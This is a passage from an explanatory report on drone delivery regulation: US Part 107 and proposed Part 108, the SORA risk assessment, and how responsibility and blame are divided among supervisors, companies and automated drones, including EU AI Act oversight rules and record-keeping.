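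|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighs no more than 0.55 pounds, with everything attached, and has no exposed rotating parts that would cut skin | No sustained flight over open-air crowds without Remote ID |
| 2 | Would injure a person less than a rigid object delivering 11 foot-pounds of energy; no cutting parts or safety defects | As for Category 1 |
| 3 | The same, with a limit of 25 foot-pounds | Never over open-air crowds; over other people only in passing, or on a closed site where everybody knows about the drone |
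| 4 | Has an FAA airworthiness certificate | As the flight manual and the FAA allow, with the same condition on crowds as Category 1 |

In Category 3, the drone may also stay above people who are helping with the flight, or who are under a roof or in a parked vehicle that gives reasonable protection. Drones in the first three categories may cross a road but may linger over moving traffic only on a closed site.

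A one-pound weight has 11 foot-pounds of energy after falling 11 feet. A 15-pound delivery drone would reach the 25 foot-pound limit after falling only 20 inches. Even descending under a parachute at five metres per second, it would carry about 63 foot-pounds. The drone could pass only if its body absorbed much of the impact, because the rule compares injuries, and a foam nose does less damage than a steel ball with the same energy. Most delivery drones would therefore need Category 4 if they flew under Part 107, but large delivery companies mostly operate under air carrier rules and exemptions.

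The first three categories concern the harm done by a strike, the last quantity in the calculation, and set no maximum crash rate. That is reasonable for drones with little flight history, since a manufacturer can measure an impact in a laboratory long before anyone has flown the 10,000 hours needed to estimate the drone's crash rate. Manufacturers of Category 2 and 3 drones must also tell the FAA and the public if they find a defect that makes the drone too dangerous for its category.

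Category 4 has stricter reliability requirements. The owner must have the drone maintained according to the manufacturer's instructions or another method the FAA accepts, and must keep records of the work, including the condition of parts with a limited life. The FAA can also set operating limits, which could presumably include a supervision requirement.

Part 107 requires a remote pilot in all four categories of flight over people, but a more skilled pilot doesn't raise the injury limit for the drone. A drone that exceeds the 25 foot-pound limit for Category 3 can't fly in that category, even if the company promises that someone will watch it closely.

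### Part 108: how many people live below

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would use population density to decide where a company may fly. Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) says the reference would be LandScan USA, a population map from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Using a single official map would stop companies from choosing the data that suits them best.

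*FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS*, by the law firm Pillsbury, describes five population density categories, from 1 for the emptiest areas to 5 for the most crowded. Restrictions and safety measures, both technological and operational, increase with density. A permit would cover flights up to Category 3, and a company would need a certificate for Categories 4 and 5.

| Category | Approval | Technology | Human oversight |
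|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Permit or certificate | A drone design the FAA has accepted, with more safety measures as density rises | An operations supervisor, and a flight coordinator at least where the drone's instructions require one |
| 4 | Certificate | More safety measures than in Category 3 | Also a safety management system, a staff training programme and closer FAA oversight |
| 5 | Certificate | Also sensors that can find aircraft that broadcast nothing | As in Category 4 |

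Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* (2025), another law firm's summary, describes the training programme. Category 5 would require sensors because, under a right-of-way exception reported by AVweb, drones over the densest areas would have to give way even to helicopters that are not broadcasting their position. According to *Flying*, drone designs would be accepted under industry consensus standards instead of traditional case-by-case certification.

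The step from Category 3 to Category 4 therefore adds people who manage the organisation, but not necessarily anyone who watches flights. If every certificate holder also needed flight coordinators, as some accounts say, it would move a company from strategic oversight to monitored autonomy.

In every category, the proposal would ban flights over large open-air gatherings. The FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* gives concerts, sporting events and crowded parks as examples. A population map can't show when a park fills up on a warm Saturday, so operators would need local knowledge or cameras on the drones more for this rule than for any other part of the proposal.

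Density also doesn't measure how long a company flies. Suppose a hospital courier makes 40 ten-minute flights a day over a city centre with 20,000 people per square kilometre. With the same crash rate and swept area as before, and everybody outdoors, it would hit somebody about once every 26 years. The illustrative suburban service would hit somebody once every five years because it makes 50 times as many flights. If the city centre were in Category 4 and the suburb in Category 3, the courier would need a certificate, while the much larger service could operate with a permit.

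Each of the courier's flights is ten times as likely to hit somebody as a flight over the suburb, so the stricter rule makes some sense. But the comparison gives some support to commenters who told the FAA that the framework suits large, well-funded companies. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), which summarised the comments, also reports that a coalition including the Drone Service Providers Alliance objected to approving flying areas case by case.

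Drone companies and infrastructure operators objected more broadly to using density as the main measure of risk. They pointed to construction sites, mines and power facilities, where an operator can control who enters, use software to keep the drone within a set area and fit it with a parachute. The FAA (2025) describes its proposal as "performance-based", so these commenters wanted operators to get credit under it for such measures.

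They have a strong case for closed sites. A power station in a city of 5,000 people per square kilometre might have ten workers on a quarter of a square kilometre, or 40 per square kilometre. If the drone stays inside the fence, using the city's density overstates the risk more than a hundredfold. A delivery company can't clear people from a suburb, so this argument barely helps it, though a parachute works as well there as over a closed site.

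### SORA: from ground risk to required safeguards

Regulators in Europe and the UK use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), in which a company assesses the risk of its own operation and then shows that its safeguards match that risk. JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators, published the current version, *SORA Main Body 2.5*, in 2024. It sets a target of less than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground, which JARUS chose so that drones would endanger bystanders no more than crewed aviation does.

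The company first finds its ground risk class, on a scale from 1 to 10. The class depends on the drone's size, its maximum speed and the population density below, and rises by one for each tenfold increase in density. For a drone up to three metres across and no faster than 35 metres per second, the class is 5 at densities below 500 people per square kilometre, 6 below 5,000 and 7 below 50,000. A drone no more than one metre across and no faster than 25 metres per second is one class lower in each case.

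The relevant speed is the highest at which the drone can be commanded to fly, as its designer defines it. A company can't qualify for the lower class by telling its pilots to fly slowly, although it may get credit later for measures that reduce impact speed.

The risk class depends on the highest population density anywhere along the route, including a strip on each side where a failing drone could fall. For a first estimate, each strip can be as wide as the drone's flying height. A single block of flats can therefore raise the class for a whole suburban route, and flying around it has the same benefit as cutting the crash rate tenfold.

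The result depends on the population map. EASA says the main change to ground risk in version 2.5 was replacing descriptions such as "suburban" with numbers. The UK regulator's *Determining Population Density* (CAA, 2026) accepts census data, satellite-based population maps and pedestrian counts, and recommends map squares more than 200 metres wide for flights up to 500 feet. A 200-metre square in the illustrative suburb would have 80 residents. If it also had 500 pupils in a school playground at lunchtime, the density would then be at least 12,500 people per square kilometre, which is one class higher.

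JARUS lets a company correct errors in the official map with evidence such as site inspections or local knowledge. This gives people who know the town a formal role, but only before the flight.

The company can then lower its class with these measures:

- shelter, for people whom buildings protect, takes off one or two classes;
- restrictions on where or when the drone flies also take off one or two;
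- ground observation, in which the crew watches the area below and keeps the drone away from people, takes off one;
- a parachute or another way to soften the impact takes off one or two.

A reduction of one class usually represents a 90 percent cut in risk. The credit a measure earns depends on how much it reduces the risk or how well the company has proved that it does, whichever is weaker. For low assurance, the company only has to declare that the measure works, and a parachute with no other support earns no credit. Medium assurance requires evidence such as tests, and high assurance requires a check by a competent outside party.

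The company separately assesses the chance of meeting crewed aircraft, which gives an air risk class from a to d. The ground and air risk classes together determine the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), from I to VI. At higher levels, the company must show more convincingly that it can keep the drone under control. If the ground risk class is still above 7, the operation is too risky for SORA and needs the kind of certification that larger aircraft get.

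### One delivery drone through SORA

A delivery drone with a five-foot wingspan and a top speed of 30 metres per second flies 200 feet above the illustrative suburb. It is too large and too fast for the smallest size group, so it falls into the next one. The suburb has 2,000 people per square kilometre, and no part of the route exceeds 5,000, so the drone starts in ground risk class 6.

If the drone wouldn't break through the roof of an ordinary house, shelter lowers the ground risk class to 5. The next step depends on what else the company can prove. The last two columns give the SAIL for flights where the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft is low but not negligible (air risk class b) and for flights where it is moderate (class c).

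| What the company can prove | Ground risk class | SAIL in air class b | SAIL in air class c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | V | V |
| Shelter | 5 | IV | IV |
| Shelter, and a supervisor who halves the crash rate | 5 | IV | IV |
| Shelter and ground observation | 4 | III | IV |
| Shelter and a parachute worth one class | 4 | III | IV |
| Shelter and a parachute worth two classes | 3 | II | IV |

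Each class represents a tenfold reduction in risk, so halving the crash rate counts for about 0.3 of a class (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30), and the company can't claim a fraction. But JARUS lets a regulator accept several partial measures that together reach a tenfold reduction. If a supervisor halves the deaths and a softer airframe independently cuts them fivefold, the company could claim one class for the two combined.

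The final column shows that air traffic can cancel the benefit of a parachute. Near a busy hospital helipad, the company has to meet SAIL IV even if its drone could hardly hurt anyone on the ground. To reach SAIL III, the company would also have to lower the air risk, for example by flying only at certain times or avoiding certain places.

The company then has to consider what happens if a drone escapes from its route. The area at risk extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at full speed, which is 5.4 kilometres in this case. At SAIL III, the simplest level of containment is enough if the average population density in that area stays below 50,000 people per square kilometre and no outdoor crowd of more than 40,000 gathers within a kilometre of the flying area. The company needs a procedure for finding out about such crowds. To keep flying near a 60,000-seat stadium on match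 days, it needs stronger containment.

Finally, the company has to meet 17 safety objectives, six of which deal directly with the crew and human error. How robustly it must meet each objective depends on the SAIL.

| Objective | SAIL II | SAIL III | SAIL IV | SAIL V | SAIL VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crew is trained and up to date | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Crew members coordinate with one another | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
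| The crew is fit to operate | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Automation keeps human errors from pushing the drone beyond its safe flight limits | Not required | Low | Medium | High | High |
| The system recovers safely from human error | Not required | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Experts have evaluated the controls and displays for the people who use them | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

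A parachute that lowered this drone's risk class by one would not reduce the training its supervisors need, because the requirement is the same at SAIL III and SAIL IV. It would relax the three objectives in the bottom half of the table. Those objectives reflect the view that a supervisor can cause accidents as well as prevent them, which seems right, because a tired supervisor who orders the wrong 16 drones to land can do more damage than one motor failure.

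The human-factors evaluation would be a good place to test how many drones one person can supervise. JARUS says SORA can cover several drones and any level of automation. For drones that fly relative to one another, as in a light show, JARUS recommends examining failures that could affect them all. A delivery company should test its supervisors on such failures too.

#### A target for each hour, not for each town

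Under a target of one death per million flight hours, the number of deaths allowed in a city rises with the hours flown. At 30,000 ten-minute flights a day, Wing's planned maximum in Houston, a fleet would fly about 1.8 million hours a year. It could kill someone every seven months and still be just within the target. Crewed aircraft may pose the same risk per hour, but few neighbourhoods have them overhead every couple of minutes.

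The target also permits a surprising number of crashes. With the illustrative density and swept area, the drone could crash once in 16,000 hours if every person struck died. If shelter cut deaths by 90 percent, it could crash once in 1,600 hours, and if a parachute cut the remaining deaths by 90 percent, once in 160 hours. The illustrative service could then have two crashes a day, which residents would hardly accept even if nobody died.

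SORA counts only deaths and leaves other harms, including damage to important infrastructure, to separate assessments. The Wing drone that cut off electricity near Brisbane would not count against the target, so companies and regulators also need a limit on crashes. Supervisors may be more useful for meeting the crash limit than the death limit, because a parachute does not keep a drone off a power line.

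### How much credit a supervisor gets

Under the proposed Part 108, a company could not gain access to denser areas by supervising its drones more closely. Even with a pilot assigned to every drone, it would still need a certificate to fly in Category 4. Closer supervision doesn't relax Part 107's injury limits either. SORA comes closest to giving credit for human intervention, but only when the people involved can see something relevant to safety.

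Ground observation lowers a flight's ground risk class by one, so the crew should be able to keep the drone away from about nine in ten of the people it would otherwise endanger. One person supervising a single drone with a sharp camera might manage this over a quiet park, but a supervisor of 16 drones could not, especially with Wing's deliberately low-resolution images.

SORA also lowers the air risk by one class if the pilot keeps the drone in sight or has an observer alongside who watches for aircraft. This reduction can't bring the risk down to class a, the lowest. In the worked case with a parachute worth one class, moving from air class c to b would reduce the SAIL from IV to III. But companies that fly beyond visual line of sight have usually removed their observers to save money, and a remote supervisor following a map doesn't qualify.

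JARUS assumes that an observer can't spot aircraft more than two nautical miles away, and says a message from an observer farther from the pilot should reach the pilot within 15 seconds. If a helicopter and a drone approach each other at a combined 85 metres per second, two nautical miles gives 44 seconds of warning. A message that takes 15 seconds to arrive would leave 29 seconds, enough for the 11-second response in the earlier example. Observers can therefore give enough warning in good visibility, though each one covers only a small part of a delivery area.

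Supervisors can also reduce how often a company loses control of a drone. Under SORA, a flight is under control while the crew can still manage it without putting anyone in immediate danger. If something goes wrong, the crew is supposed to use contingency procedures to return the flight to normal or end it safely. The company gets no credit for having a supervisor who does this, but she may help it reach the reliability required at its SAIL.

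Regulators are right not to give companies automatic credit for reducing risk when they add a human supervisor. Her effect depends on how many drones she oversees, what commands she can give and how quickly faults develop, so a supervisor who halves the risk with four drones may not reduce it at all with 40. Regulators should still give credit to a company that shows its supervision reduces risk, but only at the ratio of drones to supervisors it tested.

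Gathering that evidence would take time. Suppose a company knew that its drones would crash 12 times a year on average without supervisors. If supervisors made no difference, it would still record six or fewer crashes in about 5 percent of years, so a count that low would suggest that they help. But even if supervisors halved the crash rate, the count would be that low in only about 61 percent of years. The company would also need to know the unsupervised rate, which it could estimate by flying unsupervised over farmland, where the obstacles are different, or by simulating what each drone would have done if nobody had intervened.

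## Who is responsible when software flies the drone

A company that claims credit for its supervisors implies that they can prevent accidents, so after a crash people will ask why they didn't prevent it. The answer depends on what the law expects of a supervisor and what her employer lets her do.

After a drone injures someone, investigators may ask whether anybody broke the aviation rules, a court may decide who pays the injured person, and prosecutors may look for a crime. The dispute over the proposed Part 108 is mainly about responsibility under the aviation rules. In the US, an employer usually has to pay for harm an employee negligently causes at work, so a delivery company can be liable even when the rules put its pilot in command.

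### A named pilot or a company

Under Part 107, a person with an FAA remote pilot certificate is directly responsible for each flight. The pilot must be able to direct the drone, and may break the rules in an emergency as far as necessary. The certificate requires a knowledge test but no flying test. DRONELIFE points out that the individual is responsible even when the flight is for a company, and that waivers covering a whole company's flights had to be in one person's name.

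According to Pillsbury, Part 108 would shift responsibility for following the rules to the operating company, which would have to ensure that its staff are properly trained. The FAA says that neither the operations supervisor nor a flight coordinator would need a pilot certificate. The agency could still change this in the final rule.

Under the proposal, one individual, the operations supervisor, would still have final authority over all of the company's drones. In Wing's planned Houston network, one person might be responsible for 1,800 of them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that the proposal uses "operator" inconsistently, which leaves it unclear who in a large company has which duties. For example, a store manager at a retailer that runs its own drones might press the drone team to keep flying in a rising wind. The rule would bind the retailer, but the manager might not know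 whether it also binds him.

Regulation (EU) 2019/947, the main EU rule on flying drones, divides responsibility between the company, which it treats as the operator, and the remote pilot. For flights that need an authorisation, the company writes the procedures, trains the staff and designates a remote pilot. The remote pilot must follow the authorisation, avoid other aircraft and stop the flight if it becomes dangerous.

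The EU's basic aviation law defines a remote pilot as someone who either flies the drone by hand or monitors it and can change its course at any time. A supervisor who can only make a drone land fits this definition awkwardly. If nobody can intervene, Regulation 2019/947 classifies the operation as autonomous and requires the company to allocate the pilot's duties properly, so the duties still apply when there is no pilot. But an employee who cannot change the drone's course cannot fulfil the duty to avoid other aircraft, so the company has to meet it through the drone's design.

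| | Part 107 | Proposed Part 108 | EU Regulation 2019/947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must keep the flight within the rules? | The remote pilot in command | The company | The company and the remote pilot, each with separate duties |
| Which individual has authority? | A pilot, for each flight | The operations supervisor, for all flights | A remote pilot, if one can intervene |
| Does that person need a certificate? | Yes | No | The person needs the training that the authorisation specifies |

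### The dispute over certificates

Transport unions want a certificated person in charge. The Transportation Trades Department (TTD), a federation of 39 unions that includes the Air Line Pilots Association, recommended in *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing “Beyond Visual Line of Sight”* (2025) that remote pilots meet the same standards as commercial pilots of crewed aircraft. The FAA had argued that certificates don't suit flights beyond visual line of sight because the pilot's role "has and will continue to decrease", as quoted by DroneXL. TTD replied that many of a pilot's duties, such as avoiding other aircraft, remain at least partly with the person on the ground.

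Other crewed-aviation groups agree. Their coalition wants the FAA to certify key Part 108 staff, according to Moore, an editor at the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). In a letter published by AOPA (2025), the coalition said it would support a supplementary proposal, which would delay the rule but let people comment on the changes.

According to DroneXL (2025), Pilot Institute suggested that flight coordinators hold the Part 107 certificate with an added rating for autonomous BVLOS flight. The company compared them with airline dispatchers, who need a certificate and 200 hours of training. Pilot Institute sells drone training and would gain from such a requirement, but the comparison is a good one. A US airline dispatcher shares responsibility with the captain for planning and releasing a domestic flight, while a drone supervisor has no captain on board who can act.

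TTD also thinks the proposed five hours of experience is too low. It points to airline and charter operations, which require at least 25 hours of commercial flights with a check pilot. More hours would help trainees learn the routine, but few would see an unplanned landing. At the illustrative rate of one in 1,000 flights, a trainee who follows one drone at a time would have only a 14 percent chance of seeing one in 25 hours. TTD argues that training flights should not count towards the requirement because they never fully reproduce commercial flying. That may be true of ordinary days, but trainees would still need a simulator to practise for emergencies.

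On the other side, companies want rules that fit a fleet. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, blames the patchwork of waivers and exemptions for limiting growth and slowing innovation. The safety argument for holding the company responsible is that it chooses the drone, the supervision ratio, the wind limit and the date of each software update. If an update makes drones misread their height, as happened at Pendleton, punishing the pilot on duty does not remove the fault from the rest of the fleet, but making the company responsible gives it a reason to fix every drone.

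DroneUp, a drone delivery company, supports the overall structure of Part 108 but opposes removing the remote pilot's role. An alternative published by DroneXL (2025) would make the remote pilot in command the only required role for simple, low-risk flights under human control. This would suit a roof inspection with one pilot and one drone, where an operations supervisor would add little.

The FAA could meet much of the unions' demand by certifying supervisors, without making them responsible for everything. A certificate would show that someone outside the company had tested a supervisor's knowledge, while the company stayed responsible for its software, staffing and limits. It would also help her refuse an unsafe order, because she could tell her manager that she might lose her certificate if she obeyed. This is a better argument for a certificate than flying skill, which she hardly uses.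 The test would have to be new, since the Part 107 test was not written for people who supervise 16 drones.

Holding a company responsible works only if breaking the rules costs it more than following them. The illustrative service of 2,000 flights a day spends at least $330,000 a year on supervisors. If it dismissed them and the FAA fined it $75,000 for each accident that followed, it would still save money with four accidents a year. Compensation could cost it far more, but the most effective threat is probably losing permission to fly, because that would stop its income.

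### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described the danger of blaming the nearest human. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a **moral crumple zone**, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

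One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but the airline and the aircraft's designers had helped to create the situation they were in.

A closer comparison with drone supervision is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The NTSB found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, that the software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, and that Uber had done too little to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver deserved some of the blame, because she had only one car to watch and could brake,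 and the NTSB thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But Uber had designed a job in which a lapse of attention was likely.

A supervisor who monitors 50 drones and can give them only two commands is much less to blame for an accident than one with fewer drones and more control. If each flight lasts ten minutes, five of her drones take off every minute. Spending 11 seconds on each launch would take 55 seconds, leaving her almost no time to watch the drones already in the air. If one of them hit a cable, the company could truthfully announce that a trained person had been monitoring the flight, and the public might assume that she had missed something. The announcement would be much less misleading if it included how many other drones she was monitoring and which commands she could have given.

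### When it is fair to blame a person

A person is fairly to blame for failing to prevent an accident only if she had:

- the information to recognise the danger;
- enough time to act on it;
- the authority to act without asking anyone;
- a command that would have made the situation better.

If one of these was missing, investigators should find out who could have provided it. This might be the manufacturer that left out a hold command or the manager who raised the number of drones per supervisor from 16 to 50. A supervisor who ignored an alert can't use the resulting lack of information as an excuse.

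Authority is the easiest condition to meet on paper but the hardest to check, because a company may tell its supervisors that they can pause launches whenever they like, then ask them to explain every late delivery. An inspector could look for pauses that turned out to be unnecessary and ask what happened to the people who ordered them. If there were no unnecessary pauses, the supervisors may be afraid to use the command.

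| | Per-flight review | Monitored autonomy | Strategic oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Good if the reviewer has recent pictures and local news | Good for weather and broadcasting aircraft, poor for hazards on the ground | Good for faults that appear in fleet data, poor for new hazards |
| Time | Four minutes may be enough; 30 seconds is not | Enough for an approaching storm, seldom for a cable | Usually days or weeks |
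| Authority | Real if refusing a flight does not count against the reviewer | Real if pausing launches does not count against the supervisor | Often belongs to managers instead of the engineers who know the risk |
| Command | Hold the flight | Pause launches, or land on whatever is below | Change a limit, delay an update or suspend the service |

A reviewer who approves a flight over a festival marked on her map meets all four conditions and deserves blame. If nobody told her about a crane, as in Tolleson, the people who decided how to look for cranes are at fault.

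Responsibility is more often shared under monitored autonomy. In the Wing simulator study, some supervisors were slow to pause launches. They had the time, the authority and the right command, but the change in the weather report was easy to miss. If this had happened over a real town, the person who chose how to display the report would have shared the blame.

Flight coordinators under Part 108 could face a similar problem. Commenters summarised by DLA Piper warned that coordinators might be able to give only high-level commands. If so, they would have a duty to intervene in some situations where they lacked the power to do so.

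In strategic oversight, the people who set the limits have time to think, so it is fairer to blame them for a bad decision, but they can be hard to identify. If engineers recommend a wind limit of 22 miles per hour and a vice-president raises it to 26, the decision may be attributed to the company even though one person overruled the advice. Companies should name the person who approved each limit and give that person the power to suspend the service.

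### What European AI law adds

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) contains a similar test for high-risk AI systems. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice odd behaviour, interpret their output, avoid relying on them too much, override them and stop them safely. The article covers information, authority and commands, but it does not list time separately, although oversight can hardly be effective without it.

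Article 14 of the AI Act applies to drones only indirectly, because the Act leaves drone safety mainly to existing laws. Its Article 108 (unrelated to the American Part 108) amends the EU's basic aviation law. When the European Commission writes aviation rules about AI safety components, it must now take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight.

Aviation does not yet seem to have a binding version of Article 14. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which it says proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in the aviation domains that Article 108 covers. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to the rules for each domain, according to Unmanned Airspace. When EASA (2026) described its AI work to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, NPA 2025-07 was still a proposal, and the second proposal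 was not among the recent publications it listed.

EASA divides authority between people and AI into four levels.

| Level | What the AI does | A drone example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Software sorts old flight records |
| 1 | Helps a person understand a situation or decide | Software suggests a route that a reviewer can reject |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | A drone flies itself while a supervisor watches |
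| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A drone flies itself with nobody watching |

The 2024 edition of EASA's concept paper on AI also splits Level 2 into "cooperation" (2A), where the person keeps full authority over what the AI does, and "collaboration" (2B), where that authority is only partial. A supervisor with two drones could be at Level 2A, but one with 50 who mostly waits for alerts is close to Level 3, regardless of her job title. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions and who remains responsible under advanced automation.

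NPA 2025-07 covers only Levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) addressed Level 3, the level closest to strategic oversight, in a draft concept paper in June. The draft includes operations in which the person is remote or absent, and comments on it closed on 12 August. EASA was sensible to start with the levels where it has more experience, but responsibility is hardest to assign at Level 3.

The levels also apply only to AI. They may cover a camera trained to recognise people but not an autopilot that follows rules written by engineers. Two supervisors with the same screens and commands could therefore work under different rules because of differences in software that they never see.

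### Records for an investigator

An investigator can judge whether blame is fair only if the company has kept the right records. Under Part 108, flight records would include the time, the full path and the staff assigned, and companies would typically keep them for 24 months, according to Drone Industry Review (2025), a trade site. The EU requires operators with an authorisation to keep information on their flights for at least three years. These records show where a drone went and who was on duty, but not necessarily what that person saw or who decided the flight was safe enough, so each model needs additional records.

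For each flight, the company should save the plan, map, pictures and weather report that the reviewer saw, how long she spent on them, her decision, and any reason she gave for it. It should also record any changes to the route after her approval, since otherwise she may appear to have approved a plan she never saw.

For monitored autonomy, the records should show how many drones the supervisor was monitoring at each moment, and who had control during a handover. For every alert, the investigator needs the times when the drone detected the problem, the message appeared, the supervisor responded and the drone received her command. The clocks have to be synchronized, because if the supervisor's computer clock is five seconds ahead of the drone's, an 11-second response will look like 16 seconds.

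For strategic oversight, the company should record which software, map and limits each drone was using. For every limit and update, it should keep the test results, the name of the person who approved it and any objections. It also needs records of fault counts, overrides and the reasons for restarting after a stop.

Storage space is not a good reason to leave these out. If a drone logs 100 numbers a second at four bytes each, a ten-minute flight takes 240 kilobytes. Two years of flights by the illustrative service would take about 350 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Video of every supervisor's screen would take much more space, but the company could instead save the data and the display software version, and rebuild the screen when an investigator needs it.

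Companies may be more reluctant to record their managers' decisions than their supervisors' actions. If a company logs every click a supervisor makes but keeps no record of the meeting that tripled her workload, an investigator will find it much easier to blame her than her manager. The company should keep both sets of records for the same length of time, with a copy that neither the supervisor nor her manager can alter.

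Automatic logs also miss things that people have to report themselves, such as a supervisor's realisation that she had been watching the wrong drone. Pilot Institute recommended drawing on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which people confidentially report safety problems, including their own mistakes. The FAA generally does not penalise someone for an unintentional violation that she reports to the system within ten days. That protection would matter less to a supervisor with no certificate to lose. She would also need her employer to promise not to punish her for an honest report.
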